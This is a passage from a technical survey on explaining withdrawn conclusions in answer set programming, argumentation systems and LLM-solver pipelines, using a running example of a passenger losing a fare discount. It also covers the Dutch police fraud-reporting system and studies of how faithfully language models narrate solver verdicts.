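On Tuesday, s(CASP) tries the first rule and fails, because there is no lapse on record. It then succeeds with the second. Fixed templates turn the proof into English: "not" becomes "there is no evidence that", and the arrow becomes "because". Programmers can also supply a phrase for each atom, such as "Ada holds an employer's pass". The explanation would then read:

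> There is no evidence that Ada gets the discount, because
> - Ada is a resident, because there is no evidence that Ada's registration has lapsed, and
> - Ada holds an employer's pass.

This matches the proof, but it would confuse Ada. Her residence counts in favour of the discount, but it appears as a reason she does not get the discount, because the dual rule contains that unnecessary condition. "There is no evidence" might also lead her to look for a missing document, when the problem is a document the office already has. A programmer can replace this phrase with "Ada does not get the discount".

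On Friday the first rule succeeds:

> There is no evidence that Ada gets the discount, because
> – there is no evidence that Ada is a resident, because Ada's registration has lapsed.

The explanation no longer includes the pass. Asking for another proof does not bring it back, because the second rule applies only to residents. If the programmer had written "not pass" before "resident" in the original rule, Friday's explanation would include the pass and leave out the lapse. Arias and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program advises against laser eye surgery for a patient called Peter. Peter is short of money, and the program also recommends corrective lenses for him. Either reason is enough to rule out surgery, but the explanation includes only his lack of money. Arias and colleagues note that s(CASP) could produce every proof if the dual rules lacked the extra conditions, but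 it would have to do more searching.

Of the methods considered here, s(CASP) comes closest to reporting the steps it took, because its tree is the path of the successful proof. The tree leaves out failed attempts, such as Tuesday's search for a lapse.

Its treatment of "not" is especially useful before the system withdraws a conclusion. Arias and colleagues tested it on a program that advises doctors on chronic heart failure, based on nearly 80 pages of rules. The program recommends ACE inhibitors for a patient partly because there is no evidence of pregnancy or of past angioedema, a type of swelling. If someone later records a pregnancy and the program withdraws the recommendation, a doctor who read the first explanation will already know why the pregnancy matters.

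### Explanations built from a finished model

In the same test, Arias and colleagues also ran xclingo, which adds explanations to the solver clingo. Its explanation for the ACE inhibitors included the diagnosis and a heart measurement but omitted the dangers for which the program had found no evidence. This omission is deliberate, as the derivations in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) never use "not" conditions. The paper gives the example of a lamp that stays off for 20 time steps. A full account would list every combination of actions that could have turned it on but did not occur. With suitable annotations, xclingo reports only that a switch was open at the start.

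Programmers attach sentences to rules or atoms, and xclingo arranges the sentences in a tree. On Monday it might print "Ada travels at a discount" with "Ada is a registered resident" underneath. On Tuesday it has nothing to print about the discount, because it explains only atoms that are in the answer set. The office could get round this by adding explicit rules for the opposite result:

full_fare ← pass
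full_fare ← lapsed

Tuesday's explanation would then be "Ada pays the full fare" with "Ada holds an employer's pass" underneath. On Friday xclingo would print two alternative trees, one with the pass and one with the lapse, so Ada would learn about both obstacles. But every exception to the discount needs a matching rule for the full fare. If the city added an exception without one, some passengers would lose their discount without any explanation.

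Sometimes the law specifies what replaces the withdrawn conclusion. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) wrote parts of the Italian Criminal Code as an answer set program. An act counts as theft by snatching unless the snatching caused violence to the person, in which case it is robbery. When evidence of violence is added, explaining why the act is robbery also explains most of why it is no longer theft by snatching.

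*Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related tool, xASP2, which explains both present and absent atoms. The tool first works out which atoms are settled without guessing. It then looks for a smallest set of other atoms that must be assumed false to reconstruct the answer set, and builds the graph from there. If an atom is found absent at this second stage for lack of support, the graph links it to one failed condition in each of its rules. Atoms already false at the first stage get no arrows. Ada's program involves no guessing, so under these definitions the graph for her missing discount is a single point with no reason attached. The circular atoms t and u also become single points, so the graph avoids the endless "because" but gives no explanation for them.

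The donkey does involve a guess, and Eiter and colleagues show how all three tools explain its sale:

| Tool | Why the manager sells the donkey |
|---|---|
| xclingo | It is a donkey and it is old |
| xASP2 | It is a donkey, it is old, and we assume that it is not a musician |
| s(CASP) | It is a donkey, it is old, and there is no evidence that it is a musician, on the assumption that the manager sells it |

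The s(CASP) explanation is circular because it assumes the sale in order to explain it, but this circularity correctly shows that the rules left open whether the donkey would be sold. A reader of the xclingo explanation would instead think that the donkey's age determined whether it was sold.

### What the solver did

According to Dovier and colleagues, a modern solver first replaces the variables in the rules with particular names, then searches for answer sets with techniques such as conflict-driven learning. In conflict-driven learning, the solver guesses whether an atom holds and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it analyses the cause, records a constraint that rules out the same mistake, and goes back to try something else. These constraints are similar to the nogoods of Doyle and de Kleer.

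Suppose every musician has a stage, and the town bans musicians from having one. A solver might guess that the donkey is a musician, derive that it has a stage, and detect that this violates the ban. It would then record that the donkey cannot be a musician and derive that the manager sells it. Another solver might guess the sale first and reach the same stable model without ever violating the ban.

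An explanation computed only from the rules and that model must be the same for both solvers, so it cannot show what either of them did. Here xclingo would again cite the donkey's age. A graph of the kind Pontelli and colleagues define would mark "musician" as assumed false, although one of the solvers had refuted it. Both explanations validly derive the sale, but they omit the ban, which is why the donkey could not have been a musician.

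The newer version of xclingo explicitly separates explaining an answer set from finding it. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) describes a second program that takes the original rules and the true atoms of a finished answer set, but no information about how the solver found that answer set. Each answer set of the second program corresponds to one explanation. The 2020 version recorded which rules had "fired", but this meant only that their conditions held in the answer set, not that the solver had used them to find it.

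Pontelli and colleagues had good reasons not to print the whole search. A full trace includes failed paths and mixes the work on one atom with the work on many others. If s follows from r or from t, and only t is true, a reader who wants to know why s holds does not need to see the solver examine r. As with MYCIN's traces, this justifies leaving steps out but does not justify replacing them.

Pontelli and colleagues also define on-line justifications for programmers who need to see the search. A programmer can interrupt the solver, for example when it has given an atom contradictory values, and ask for the reasons behind its partial result. Pontelli and colleagues built this feature into SMODELS, an earlier solver. An on-line justification shows the state of the search when the programmer interrupts it, which a graph of the finished model cannot show.

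### Comparing two runs

Even a perfect explanation of Friday's model cannot identify what ended Ada's discount, because Friday's file does not show whether the pass or the lapse came first.

Eiter and colleagues survey one method that compares two programs. To explain why one result holds and not another, it looks for a similar program that gives the other result and reports, among other things, which rules or facts it had to remove. Suppose a rule gives the full fare to anyone without a discount, and someone asks on Friday why Ada pays it. If the method may remove only facts, it has to remove both the pass and the lapse. This tells Ada what she needs to know to get her discount back, but the method uses an imagined file for the comparison, and her question is about the real file from Monday.

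To answer it, the office can save the facts after each update and run the program on each version. The discount is in Monday's model and missing from Tuesday's, so the cause must lie in what changed between them. If Tuesday's update also included Ada's new telephone number, the comparison alone would leave two possible causes, the pass and the number. Tuesday's graph contains the pass but not the number, so the pass is the cause. The graph alone would not have been enough, because, like Doyle's record, it can also contain conditions that have not changed.

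The comparison can't always single out one cause. If the office had entered the pass and the lapse in the same overnight update, either would have been enough to end the discount, and an accurate explanation would be that both arrived together. The comparison can also mislead when a program has several stable models. On Monday a solver might return the model in which the manager sells the donkey, and on Tuesday the one in which the donkey is a musician, although nobody has changed the file. The sale would then seem to have been withdrawn for no reason. One remedy is to compare only the conclusions that hold in every stable model.

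Another approach is to update the old model instead of computing a new one. Beck describes Ticker, a system for continuously arriving data, which uses Doyle's procedure to adjust its answer set when a rule is added or removed. Each change in the model then results from a particular update. The system would still have to log the changes, since Doyle's procedure overwrites its own record.

### School places in Madrid

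*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) applies s(CASP) to the rules for admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. In its version, a pupil may get a place by meeting one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school. As an exception, pupils from non-bilingual schools who want to join a bilingual section must show that their English is good enough.

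One test pupil, st02, comes from a large family and has a sibling at the school, but has no English certificate. The system's explanation begins, "there is no evidence that st02 may obtain a school place". The first reason it gives is that the pupil meets a common requirement by belonging to a large family. As with Ada's residence, a condition in the pupil's favour appears after "because", and the pupil's parents would have to read on to the exception to find the real obstacle.

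The explanation for st02 is 19 lines long, while the one for a successful pupil is 11. Much of the extra length comes from ruling out every other way of getting a place. Schools may admit pupils under their own criteria, so the explanation states that st02 is not a foreign student and does not belong to a particular ethnic group. It also rules out any other criterion, which it calls "VarO", a variable name that means nothing to a parent.

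The treatment of missing information is more helpful. For pupil st04, the office does not know whether the family receives a minimum-income benefit or whether the pupil has an English certificate. The system finds a proof that the pupil gets a place, which assumes that the family receives the benefit and the pupil has the certificate. It also finds a proof that the pupil does not get a place, which assumes that the family does not receive the benefit. If the office then learns that the family does not receive it, only the proof of refusal remains. Someone who has seen both proofs can tell which information decided the matter without comparing separate runs.

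### From trees to readable prose

Shortening such explanations can help people learn the rules behind them. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested this with 99 participants, using explanations from xclingo. In one task, participants saw two cacti with an explanation of why each grows slowly, then judged six new cacti without explanations. Other tasks involved flowers and mushrooms. Some participants saw the full explanations, while others saw versions that grouped similar details (such as "water or mud"), removed details that made no difference, or did both.

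Participants who saw grouped details were more accurate than those who saw the full explanations. Those who saw explanations with both changes were also faster. The changes had no significant effect on confidence, and participants rated all versions about equally useful.

The study offers less guidance on absent conclusions, because it explained only cases that qualified. Yet participants did worse on the cases that did not qualify, judging 70 per cent of them correctly, compared with 82 per cent of the cases that qualified. The researchers also wrote the negative conditions as explicit rules, because xclingo cannot explain "not".

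Removing details can also hide the reason for a later withdrawal. Saribatur and colleagues call a detail irrelevant to a chosen set of cases if, roughly, the shortened program gives the same answers as the original in all those cases, apart from the missing detail. Ada is a resident in Monday's and Tuesday's files, so for those two cases the office could shorten the rule to "discount ← not pass". If her registration lapsed while she had no pass, the original program would withdraw the discount, but the shortened one would keep it.

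Language models can make the text of an explanation more natural. In *A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization*, Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo (2026) used templates to turn each atom of an explanation into a sentence, then had a language model combine the sentences. They compared this with giving the model the raw atoms and a description of what they mean. They tested both methods on explanations of Sudoku puzzles, including explanations of absent conclusions, such as why a cell cannot contain a 2 when there is already a 2 in the same row.

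Seven experts in answer set programming compared 15 pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them:

| Measure | Templates, then language model | Atoms and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the solver's facts | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Logically correct | 92% | 82% |
| Incorrect | 2% | 7% |
| Clarity, out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.41 |
| Preferred | 46% | 28% |

Templates helped on every measure, though the test was small and the experts agreed less about faithfulness than about correctness. More of the explanations were correct than faithful, which suggests that the language model sometimes added true statements that the solver's facts did not support. This is easy to do in Sudoku, because there are often several good reasons why a number can't go in a cell. Similarly, a model given only the pass could add the lapse when explaining Ada's Friday, and the explanation would still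 be true.

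## Argumentation systems and the explanation of a defeated argument

An answer set lists only the atoms that hold, so a withdrawn conclusion no longer appears in it. In an argumentation system, a conclusion belongs to an argument, and the system can keep a defeated argument alongside the one that defeated it. An explanation can then include the original case for the conclusion as well as the reason it was withdrawn.

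### Accepted, defeated, reinstated

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. The pair is called an abstract argumentation framework. It is abstract because it ignores what the arguments are about. One can draw it as a graph with an arrow for each attack.

The grounded labelling is the most cautious of several methods for deciding which arguments to accept. An argument is IN (accepted) if it has no attackers or if all its attackers are OUT. It is OUT (defeated) if at least one attacker is IN. Labelling starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and continues until the rules yield no more labels. Any argument left over is UNDECIDED. If two arguments attack each other and have no other attackers, both are UNDECIDED, like the arguments for and against Nixon's pacifism.

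Suppose c attacks b, and b attacks a. Nothing attacks c, so c is IN, which makes b OUT. The only attacker of a is then OUT, so a is IN. In the usual terminology, c reinstates a. The table shows the labels as someone adds the arguments one at a time:

| Framework | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | IN | absent | absent |
| b attacks a | OUT | IN | absent |
| c attacks b, b attacks a | IN | OUT | IN |

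Let a be the argument that Ada gets the discount as a resident, and b the argument that she holds an employer's pass. On Tuesday b defeats a. Suppose the clerk had filed another woman's pass under Ada's name and notes the mistake on Thursday. This note is argument c, which defeats b, so Ada's discount returns. The argument graph still contains the pass and the correction, so Ada can see that there was an objection to her discount and that it failed. In Doyle's meeting example, by contrast, the support record for room 813 did not show, after the room came back, that it had ever been out.

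The graph has no dates, however, and the order it gives can differ from the order of events. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023), Lars Bengel describes a way to split a set of accepted arguments into steps, so that each step is defensible given the ones before it. In the chain above, c comes before a. This is a good order for presenting the case, because a is indefensible without c, but the office accepted a on Monday, three days before the clerk wrote the note.

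### Arguments built from rules

In structured argumentation, a program builds arguments from facts and rules. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (Hunter, 2018) defines an argument as a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where the support Φ is a set of facts and rules from which the claim α follows. In the simplest version, α must not follow from any smaller part of Φ. One argument attacks another if its claim contradicts the other's claim or something in its support. For example, an argument for taking the metro may include in its support that the metro is efficient. A second argument, that the metro is not efficient because there is a strike, attacks the first.

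Ada's pass is an undercutting defeater, so it has to attack a rule. ASPIC+, a widely used framework for structured argumentation, gives rules names, so an argument can have the claim that a certain rule does not apply. The fare example then has three arguments:

| Argument | Support | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| D | Ada is on the register; people on the register count as residents (rule 1); residents get the discount (rule 2) | Ada gets the discount |
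| P | Ada holds an employer's pass; rule 2 does not apply to pass holders | Rule 2 does not apply to Ada |
| L | Ada's registration has lapsed; rule 1 does not apply after a lapse | Rule 1 does not apply to Ada |

On Monday the program can build only D, which is IN. On Tuesday P appears and attacks D, so D is OUT. On Friday L attacks D as well. Nothing attacks P or L.

If the office had instead deleted Ada from the register on Friday, the program could no longer build D. The graph would then contain no defeated argument, and the program would again have to explain an absence.

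### Naming the attackers

The simplest explanation of a defeat names one attacker that is IN. On Friday this could be either the pass or the lapse, so Ada would again learn about only one of her two obstacles. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, define a fuller explanation, which contains every direct or indirect attacker that the accepted arguments do not defend against. For D on Friday, it contains both P and L.

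They also address questions of the form "Why this and not that?" The answer is whatever the reasons for accepting one argument share with the reasons for not accepting the other. People often leave the alternative unstated, but the attacks help identify it by showing which arguments conflict with the accepted one. However, this kind of answer compares two arguments at a single time, whereas Ada is asking about a change from one day to the next.

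A tree shows more of the dispute, with the argument in question at the top, its attackers below it, and the replies to them below that. To show that D is accepted, the tree must include a successful reply to each attacker. To show that D is defeated, it needs only one attacker to which every reply fails. On Friday a tool could therefore stop after the pass and still have a valid proof of defeat, so Ada needs a tool that shows all the branches.

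### Is Victor a researcher?

A tree can also take the form of a dialogue between a proponent, who defends a claim, and an opponent, who attacks it. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) develops such dialogues for records that contradict each other. In the paper's example, a university's records list Victor as the teacher of KR, a graduate course, and KD, an undergraduate course, but also as a teaching assistant on KD. Anyone who teaches a course is a lecturer, anyone who teaches a graduate course is a full professor, and full professors are researchers. Teaching assistants can be neither lecturers nor researchers.

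Each move in the dialogue has a number and a target, the earlier move it responds to. A party can make a claim, offer grounds for a statement, state something contrary to it, identify it as a recorded fact, concede, or pass. The proponent claims that Victor is a researcher because he is a full professor, and supports this with the two facts about KR. The opponent objects that Victor is a teaching assistant, citing his role on KD. The proponent replies that Victor is a lecturer, because he teaches KD, and so cannot be a teaching assistant. The opponent then concedes.

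As the dialogue proceeds, the program builds a tree of the statements, each labelled with the party it belongs to. It also collects the facts on the winning side, which here are that Victor teaches KR, that KR is a graduate course, and that he teaches KD. Ho and Schlobach prove that properties of the finished tree correspond to how well the claim survives the contradictions. They measure this with the largest consistent selections of the facts:

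| Property of the tree | What it proves about the claim |
|---|---|
| The proponent answers every objection, without self-contradiction or redundant arguments | It follows from at least one selection ("possible") |
| In addition, no objection is itself defensible | It follows from every selection ("plausible") |
| The proponent answers every objection without self-contradiction, and the tree is finite | It follows from the facts common to all selections ("surest") |

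By their definition, Victor's records have three such selections. (The paper lists six, but one is inconsistent and two can be enlarged.) Victor is a researcher in two of the three and a teaching assistant in the other, so the correct answer is that he is possibly a researcher.

The dialogue makes the conclusion seem more certain. In its English version, the opponent concedes for lack of a counterargument, and the proponent calls Victor "certainly a lecturer". Yet the opponent could repeat that Victor is a teaching assistant, since the two claims conflict with each other equally. The dialogue ends because repetition would not advance either side's case. Ho and Schlobach point out that the opponent could defend the contrary claim in the same way, but a reader who sees only this dialogue will not know that.

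A winning tree always shows that the claim is acceptable, but the procedure may fail to find a tree for an acceptable claim. With the rules "Q if P" and "P if Q", for example, it can loop forever while building an argument. It is therefore guaranteed to find a tree only if argument building always ends. A lost dialogue is also weak evidence that a claim is defeated, since an argument based on Ada's being a resident might lose while another for the same claim, based on her being a student, wins.

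The method also handles conflicting records better than it handles exceptions. Suppose the office writes the fare rule as a ban on having both a pass and a discount. Ada's registration and her pass then conflict, neither has priority, and one consistent selection includes the registration but not the pass. The discount would still be "possible" on Tuesday, and the proponent could win a dialogue for it. To prevent this, the office would have to give the pass priority, but Ho and Schlobach leave preferences to future work.

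### From one graph to the next

All these explanations concern a single state of the graph. Kampik and colleagues compare the graphs before and after an update. In their graphs, arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each has an initial strength. In the simplest of the formulas they use, the final strength σ of an argument x is

σ(x) = τ(x) + Σ σ(supporters of x) − Σ σ(attackers of x),

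where τ(x) is its initial strength. They choose two arguments and ask why their order changed, for example why selling a commodity used to be the stronger option and buying it now is.

Their method reverses some of the changes and recalculates to identify the sufficient, counterfactual and necessary explanations of the change.

The three kinds differ more clearly if we change the original fare example so that Ada's pass was a mistake. In this version, the reduced fare has an initial strength of 5, the full fare has 4, and each new argument has 2. The pass and the lapse attack the reduced fare, and the clerk's note attacks the pass.

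| Day | New argument | Reduced fare | Full fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | none | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | pass on file | 3 | 4 |
| Thursday | the pass is another woman's | 5 | 4 |
| Friday | registration lapsed | 3 | 4 |

When Monday is compared with Friday, the pass and the lapse are each a sufficient explanation, because either alone would have made the full fare prevail. Only the lapse is a counterfactual explanation. Without it, the clerk's note would cancel the pass and the reduced fare would prevail again, whereas removing the pass would change nothing. The necessary explanation contains both the pass and the lapse, because at least one of them had to occur.

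Ada needs the counterfactual explanation on Friday, since she only has to renew her registration. But she lost her discount twice that week, and comparing Monday with Friday shows only one change. To explain both losses, the office has to compare each graph with the one just before it. Under all three definitions, the pass then explains Tuesday's change, the note Thursday's and the lapse Friday's.

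The program calculates the strengths first and then looks for these explanations. It tries combinations of changed arguments, leaving out any that could not affect the two arguments being compared. Calculating strengths was reasonably fast in graphs of up to 1,000 arguments, but finding all the explanations took up to about 12.5 seconds in graphs of no more than 100. An explanation found this way can be faithful to the event, but it does not describe how the program calculated either fare.

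### Reporting fraud to the Dutch police

Since September 2019, the Dutch police have used an argumentation system on their website to help process complaints from people who think they are victims of online trade fraud. Daphne Odekerken, who helped develop the system, wrote in the 2023 handbook edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues that hundreds of people used it every day.

The citizen first describes what happened in ordinary language, and text-matching programs extract the facts. The system has 43 rules, tries to settle seven conclusions, and can ask about 30 facts. It uses grounded labelling, which suits police work because it is cautious. In Odekerken's example, Tom paid for a tuba that never arrived. At first nothing attacks the argument that he was scammed, so that argument is IN. If it turns out that the postal company had delivery problems, the scam argument is OUT.

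The system therefore checks whether its conclusions are stable. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) defines a conclusion as stable if no additional information can change its status. The system asks questions whose answers could matter, in an order that police experts have set, until all seven conclusions are stable. It may drop a provisional conclusion during the conversation, but no further answer on its list can overturn the final one.

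This protects citizens from some withdrawals but not all, because stability depends on the earlier answers remaining true and covers only the facts the system can ask about. If Tom's tuba arrives a week later, he will need the police to reconsider.

Borg and Bex illustrate their explanations with a related police application that identifies fraudulent web shops. They altered its rules, partly because the police system cannot be made public. In their version, a complaint leads to an investigation, and an investigation that finds a suspicious web address leads to the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. If someone retracts the complaint, the first rule no longer applies, unless the police know the shop's owner. If the address is registered with the chamber of commerce, the second rule no longer applies, unless the registration was recently withdrawn.

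In the example, all these facts hold at once. The retraction and the argument that it does not count attack each other, as do the two arguments about the registration. One way to resolve this is to accept both the retraction and the registration, which defeats the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. The explanation then lists these two arguments and the two resulting arguments that the rules do not apply. Under grounded labelling, the conclusion is only UNDECIDED, but Borg and Bex's definition yields the same list. A reader would also need the labels to know whether the objections had succeeded or were still open.

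Odekerken describes a dashboard for police staff that similarly distinguishes the suspicious features a web shop certainly has from those it only possibly has. It also marks the information that could resolve the uncertainty, so staff can see in advance what might overturn a finding.

Researchers have also tested explanations on citizens, though not explanations of a withdrawn conclusion. ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021) describes a project in which Esther Nieuwenhuizen studied trust in the police's crime reporting tool. According to the conference abstract *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), participants used a mock version of the tool, all received the same recommendation followed by one of several explanations, and then decided whether to report a fraud.

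*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments. The first, with 717 people, compared explanations of the procedure, of the reasons, and of both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested instructions for getting the outcome a person wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust, perhaps because citizens see that the government is making an effort.

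This is encouraging for a police force, but trust that rises with any explanation does not show whether an explanation is faithful. Explanations also do not raise trust in every audience. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system, found that explanations did not affect their trust. The officers followed recommendations that agreed with their own judgment.

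### The graph and the algorithm

Researchers in this field often present argumentation as close to human thinking, and Ho and Schlobach call their explanations arguably more intuitive than earlier ones. This is plausible, because people who lose a benefit usually want to know what counted against them and whether they can answer it, and a tree of objections and replies sets out both. But Ho and Schlobach have not yet tested their dialogues on people, and Kampik and colleagues saw no real-life application in which they could evaluate theirs. The police experiments did not compare arguments with other kinds of explanation.

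Even if readers do prefer arguments, the system may not have used the graph to reach its answer. Hunter notes that an argument of the form ⟨Φ, α⟩ does not specify which proof leads from its support to its claim. Odekerken describes exact methods for checking stability that use answer set programming, so a solver like those in the previous section could compute the answer while the citizen reads about arguments. Ho and Schlobach prove that a won dialogue corresponds to a consistent selection of facts. A program could therefore settle Victor's status by searching the selections and write the dialogue afterwards, as REX might have done. The text would be the same if the program had found the answer through the dialogue, as Ho and Schlobach intend.

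If the graph correctly represents the rules and the office has kept Monday's and Tuesday's versions, Ada can learn what ended her discount, whichever algorithm computed the result.

The algorithm matters more to the explanation when it departs from the theory. Checking stability exactly can take too long, so Odekerken and colleagues developed a faster, approximate method. It never declares an unstable conclusion stable, but it sometimes fails to recognise a stable one. The system may then ask the citizen a question whose answer cannot change the conclusion. If Tom asked why the police needed to know, an explainer that worked only from the arguments would find no reason for the question. The system asked because the algorithm had failed to recognise that the conclusion was already stable.

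## Language models that report a solver's result

In most of the systems described so far, people wrote both the formal rules and the templates that turned results into English. Since 2023, researchers have given both jobs to language models. A language model translates a question into logic, a solver decides it, and a language model tells the user the result. Huang and Deng (2026) call these steps formalisation, decision and narration in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*.

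The design goes back to two 2023 systems. Logic-LM translates a problem into symbolic form, runs a solver and interprets the output. LINC translates premises and a conclusion into first-order logic and passes them to a theorem prover. Language models read ordinary sentences well but make logical mistakes that a sound solver avoids. According to Huang and Deng, the builders of such systems measured how often the final answer was right and assumed that the remaining errors came from the translation. They did not measure whether the narration matched the solver's result.

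### What a certificate covers

A solver can return a certificate with its verdict, such as a proof that a separate program can check. Anyone who runs the check doesn't have to trust the solver. But the certificate covers only the formula given to the solver, so it doesn't verify the sentence that Ada reads.

Verdicts are also easy to misread. To find out whether Ada gets the discount on Monday, a pipeline might use the solver to check whether the rules and facts could all be true while she does not get it. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning this is impossible, so Ada gets the discount. A narrator could repeat "unsatisfiable" correctly and still report that she pays the full fare.

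Huang and Deng write ρ(v) for the answer that follows from a verdict v, and ê(a) for the conclusion in the narrator's text a. In their sense, the narration is faithful if

ê(a) = ρ(v).

They prove that catching every reversed conclusion requires comparing the text's conclusion with the solver's verdict. A program that only compares the verdict quoted in the text with the solver's verdict misses a text that quotes the verdict correctly and then draws the opposite conclusion. Checking only that the text is consistent with itself misses a text that gets both the verdict and the conclusion wrong. In their experiments with five language models, misleading material in the input could make a model report the opposite of a verified verdict, and warning the model reduced this but did not eliminate it. It is more reliable to have a program compute the conclusion from the verdict and print it in place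 of the model's own.

That protects the conclusion but not the reasons given for it.

### Three checks on the report

One can check the narrator's text against the solver's run in three ways:

- **Same conclusion:** the text gives the answer that follows from the verdict.
- **Same premises:** the reasons in the text are the facts and rules that the solver's proof used.
- **Same steps:** the text gets from those premises to the conclusion in the way the proof does.

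For a withdrawn conclusion, the narrator has to describe the difference between two runs. "You lost your discount" implies that Ada had the discount in the earlier run but not in the later one, so the conclusion check has to cover both runs. The premises check also has to confirm that at least one of the reasons given changed between the runs.

Suppose the transport office runs its solver after every update, and the solver checks the registration before the pass. On Tuesday it finds a valid registration and then the pass. On Friday it finds that the registration has lapsed and stops without checking the pass.

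| Day | What the model tells Ada | What is wrong | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | "Your new pass does not affect your discount." | The solver found that she has no discount | Conclusion |
| Tuesday | "You lost your discount because your employer now pays for your travel." | The file contains nothing about who pays | Premises |
| Tuesday | "You lost your discount because we found a pass, so we did not look at your registration." | The solver looked at the registration first | Steps |
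| Friday | "You lost your discount because your registration has lapsed." | She lost it on Tuesday | Conclusion, but only if the earlier run is Tuesday's |

If the office compares Friday's run with Monday's instead, Friday's message passes all three checks, because the discount is gone, the lapse is new, and the solver's latest proof used the lapse.

The solver's logic also affects what the translator must do. LINC uses first-order logic, which is monotonic, so new facts cannot remove a conclusion. For such a prover, the translator has to supply the premise "Ada has no pass" on Monday and remove it on Tuesday. Suppose it also translates the fare rule as "residents without a pass get the discount". On Tuesday the prover can then prove neither that Ada gets the discount nor that she doesn't, because the rule covers only people without a pass. If the narrator tells her "you are not entitled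 to the discount", it presents an undercut conclusion as a rebutted one. Huang and Deng consider only questions with two possible answers, but the conclusion check here needs a third, "not settled".

Two runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to Ada. Huang and Deng cite research that found that rewording a statement without changing its meaning can change whether a model translates it correctly. If the pipeline translates the fare rule every day, Ada might lose her discount because Tuesday's translation was different. The office can rule this out by translating the rule once and storing the formula.

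Even with equivalent formulas, the solver may find a different proof. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this to produce varied training examples for language models. They reorder a problem's premises or rewrite them in equivalent forms, and the theorem prover Prover9 often reaches the same verdict with a different proof. A language model that compares Monday's and Tuesday's proofs line by line may therefore report differences that had nothing to do with the withdrawal. The steps check helps judge an account of one run, but the cause of a withdrawal has to be a change in the premises.

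### Errors in the translation

None of the three checks tests the translation into logic. If the model translates "employer's pass" as "library card", the solver will apply the wrong rule correctly, and a narrator can still report the result faithfully. Huang and Deng count a translation as faithful if it leads to the same verdict as the intended formula. By that definition, the library-card rule would be faithful whenever Ada held both a pass and a card, even though the explanation would attribute the verdict to the card.

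*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks the formula itself. Its program uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out the possible readings of a sentence, translates them into logic by fixed rules, and uses a solver to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The program accepts the formula if it finds a match and rejects it only after searching all the readings without finding one. It abstains if the search is incomplete or a sentence contains something it cannot handle. When Clark and Katz used the program to screen translations before a solver reasoned from them, every answer the system gave was correct.

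The program compares the formula with several readings because many sentences are ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different book. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48 per cent of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Accepting any legitimate reading is fair to the translator, but the check can then miss a change of reading that causes a conclusion to be withdrawn. A model could choose one reading on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the solver could reach different conclusions even though both formulas had passed.

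The check can also help a model correct its mistakes. The repair rate was 4.8 per cent without feedback, 22.8 per cent when the model was told what was wrong, and 62.6 per cent when it was shown the closest acceptable reading.

A wrong translation can make a proof succeed. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, give the example of "all animals are mammals", which is false but may be what a proof needs. Their system, Faithful-Refiner, has a language model check words such as "all" and "some" in the formulas against world knowledge. The system also tries to prove "False" in place of the intended conclusion. If that proof succeeds, the premises contradict each other, and any conclusion would follow from them.

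When Faithful-Refiner cannot prove the conclusion, a language model revises the explanation and the system tries again, up to ten times. With the best of four models, the share of explanations the prover accepted rose from 41 to 95 per cent on one set of 100 problems, and from 7 to 73 per cent on a harder set. These figures measure whether the explanations are valid, not whether they report how anyone reached the conclusion. A system that revises an explanation until it proves the result has the same weakness as REX.

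### Clear explanations of puzzle steps

*Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) tested narration separately from translation. In Hitori, a player shades some squares in a grid of numbers. No row or column may contain the same unshaded number twice, shaded squares may not share an edge, and the unshaded squares must form one connected region.

A solver can prove that a puzzle has only one solution, but the proof is usually unreadable. For one 25-by-25 grid, it has over 4 million characters. The researchers' tool therefore builds a short proof for each square, starting with those that do not depend on the connection rule. For that grid, 618 short proofs total about 63,000 characters, and pictures explain the other seven squares. The explanations are faithful to proofs that the tool built to explain the solution, and these need not match the search that found it.

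DeepSeek R1, a language model released in early 2025, turned the short proofs into prose. It received three worked examples, the two previous steps and the state of the board. Two experts rated each of 275 explanations, five from each of 55 puzzles, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges below cover two versions of the test, in which the model received either all the squares settled so far or only the relevant ones.

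| Criterion | Easy steps | Hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.96–3.34 | 4.40–4.48 |
| Contains false statements (lower is better) | 2.40–2.52 | 1.42–1.64 |
| Clear | 4.24–4.30 | 4.34 |
| Concise | 3.82–4.22 | 3.12–3.28 |

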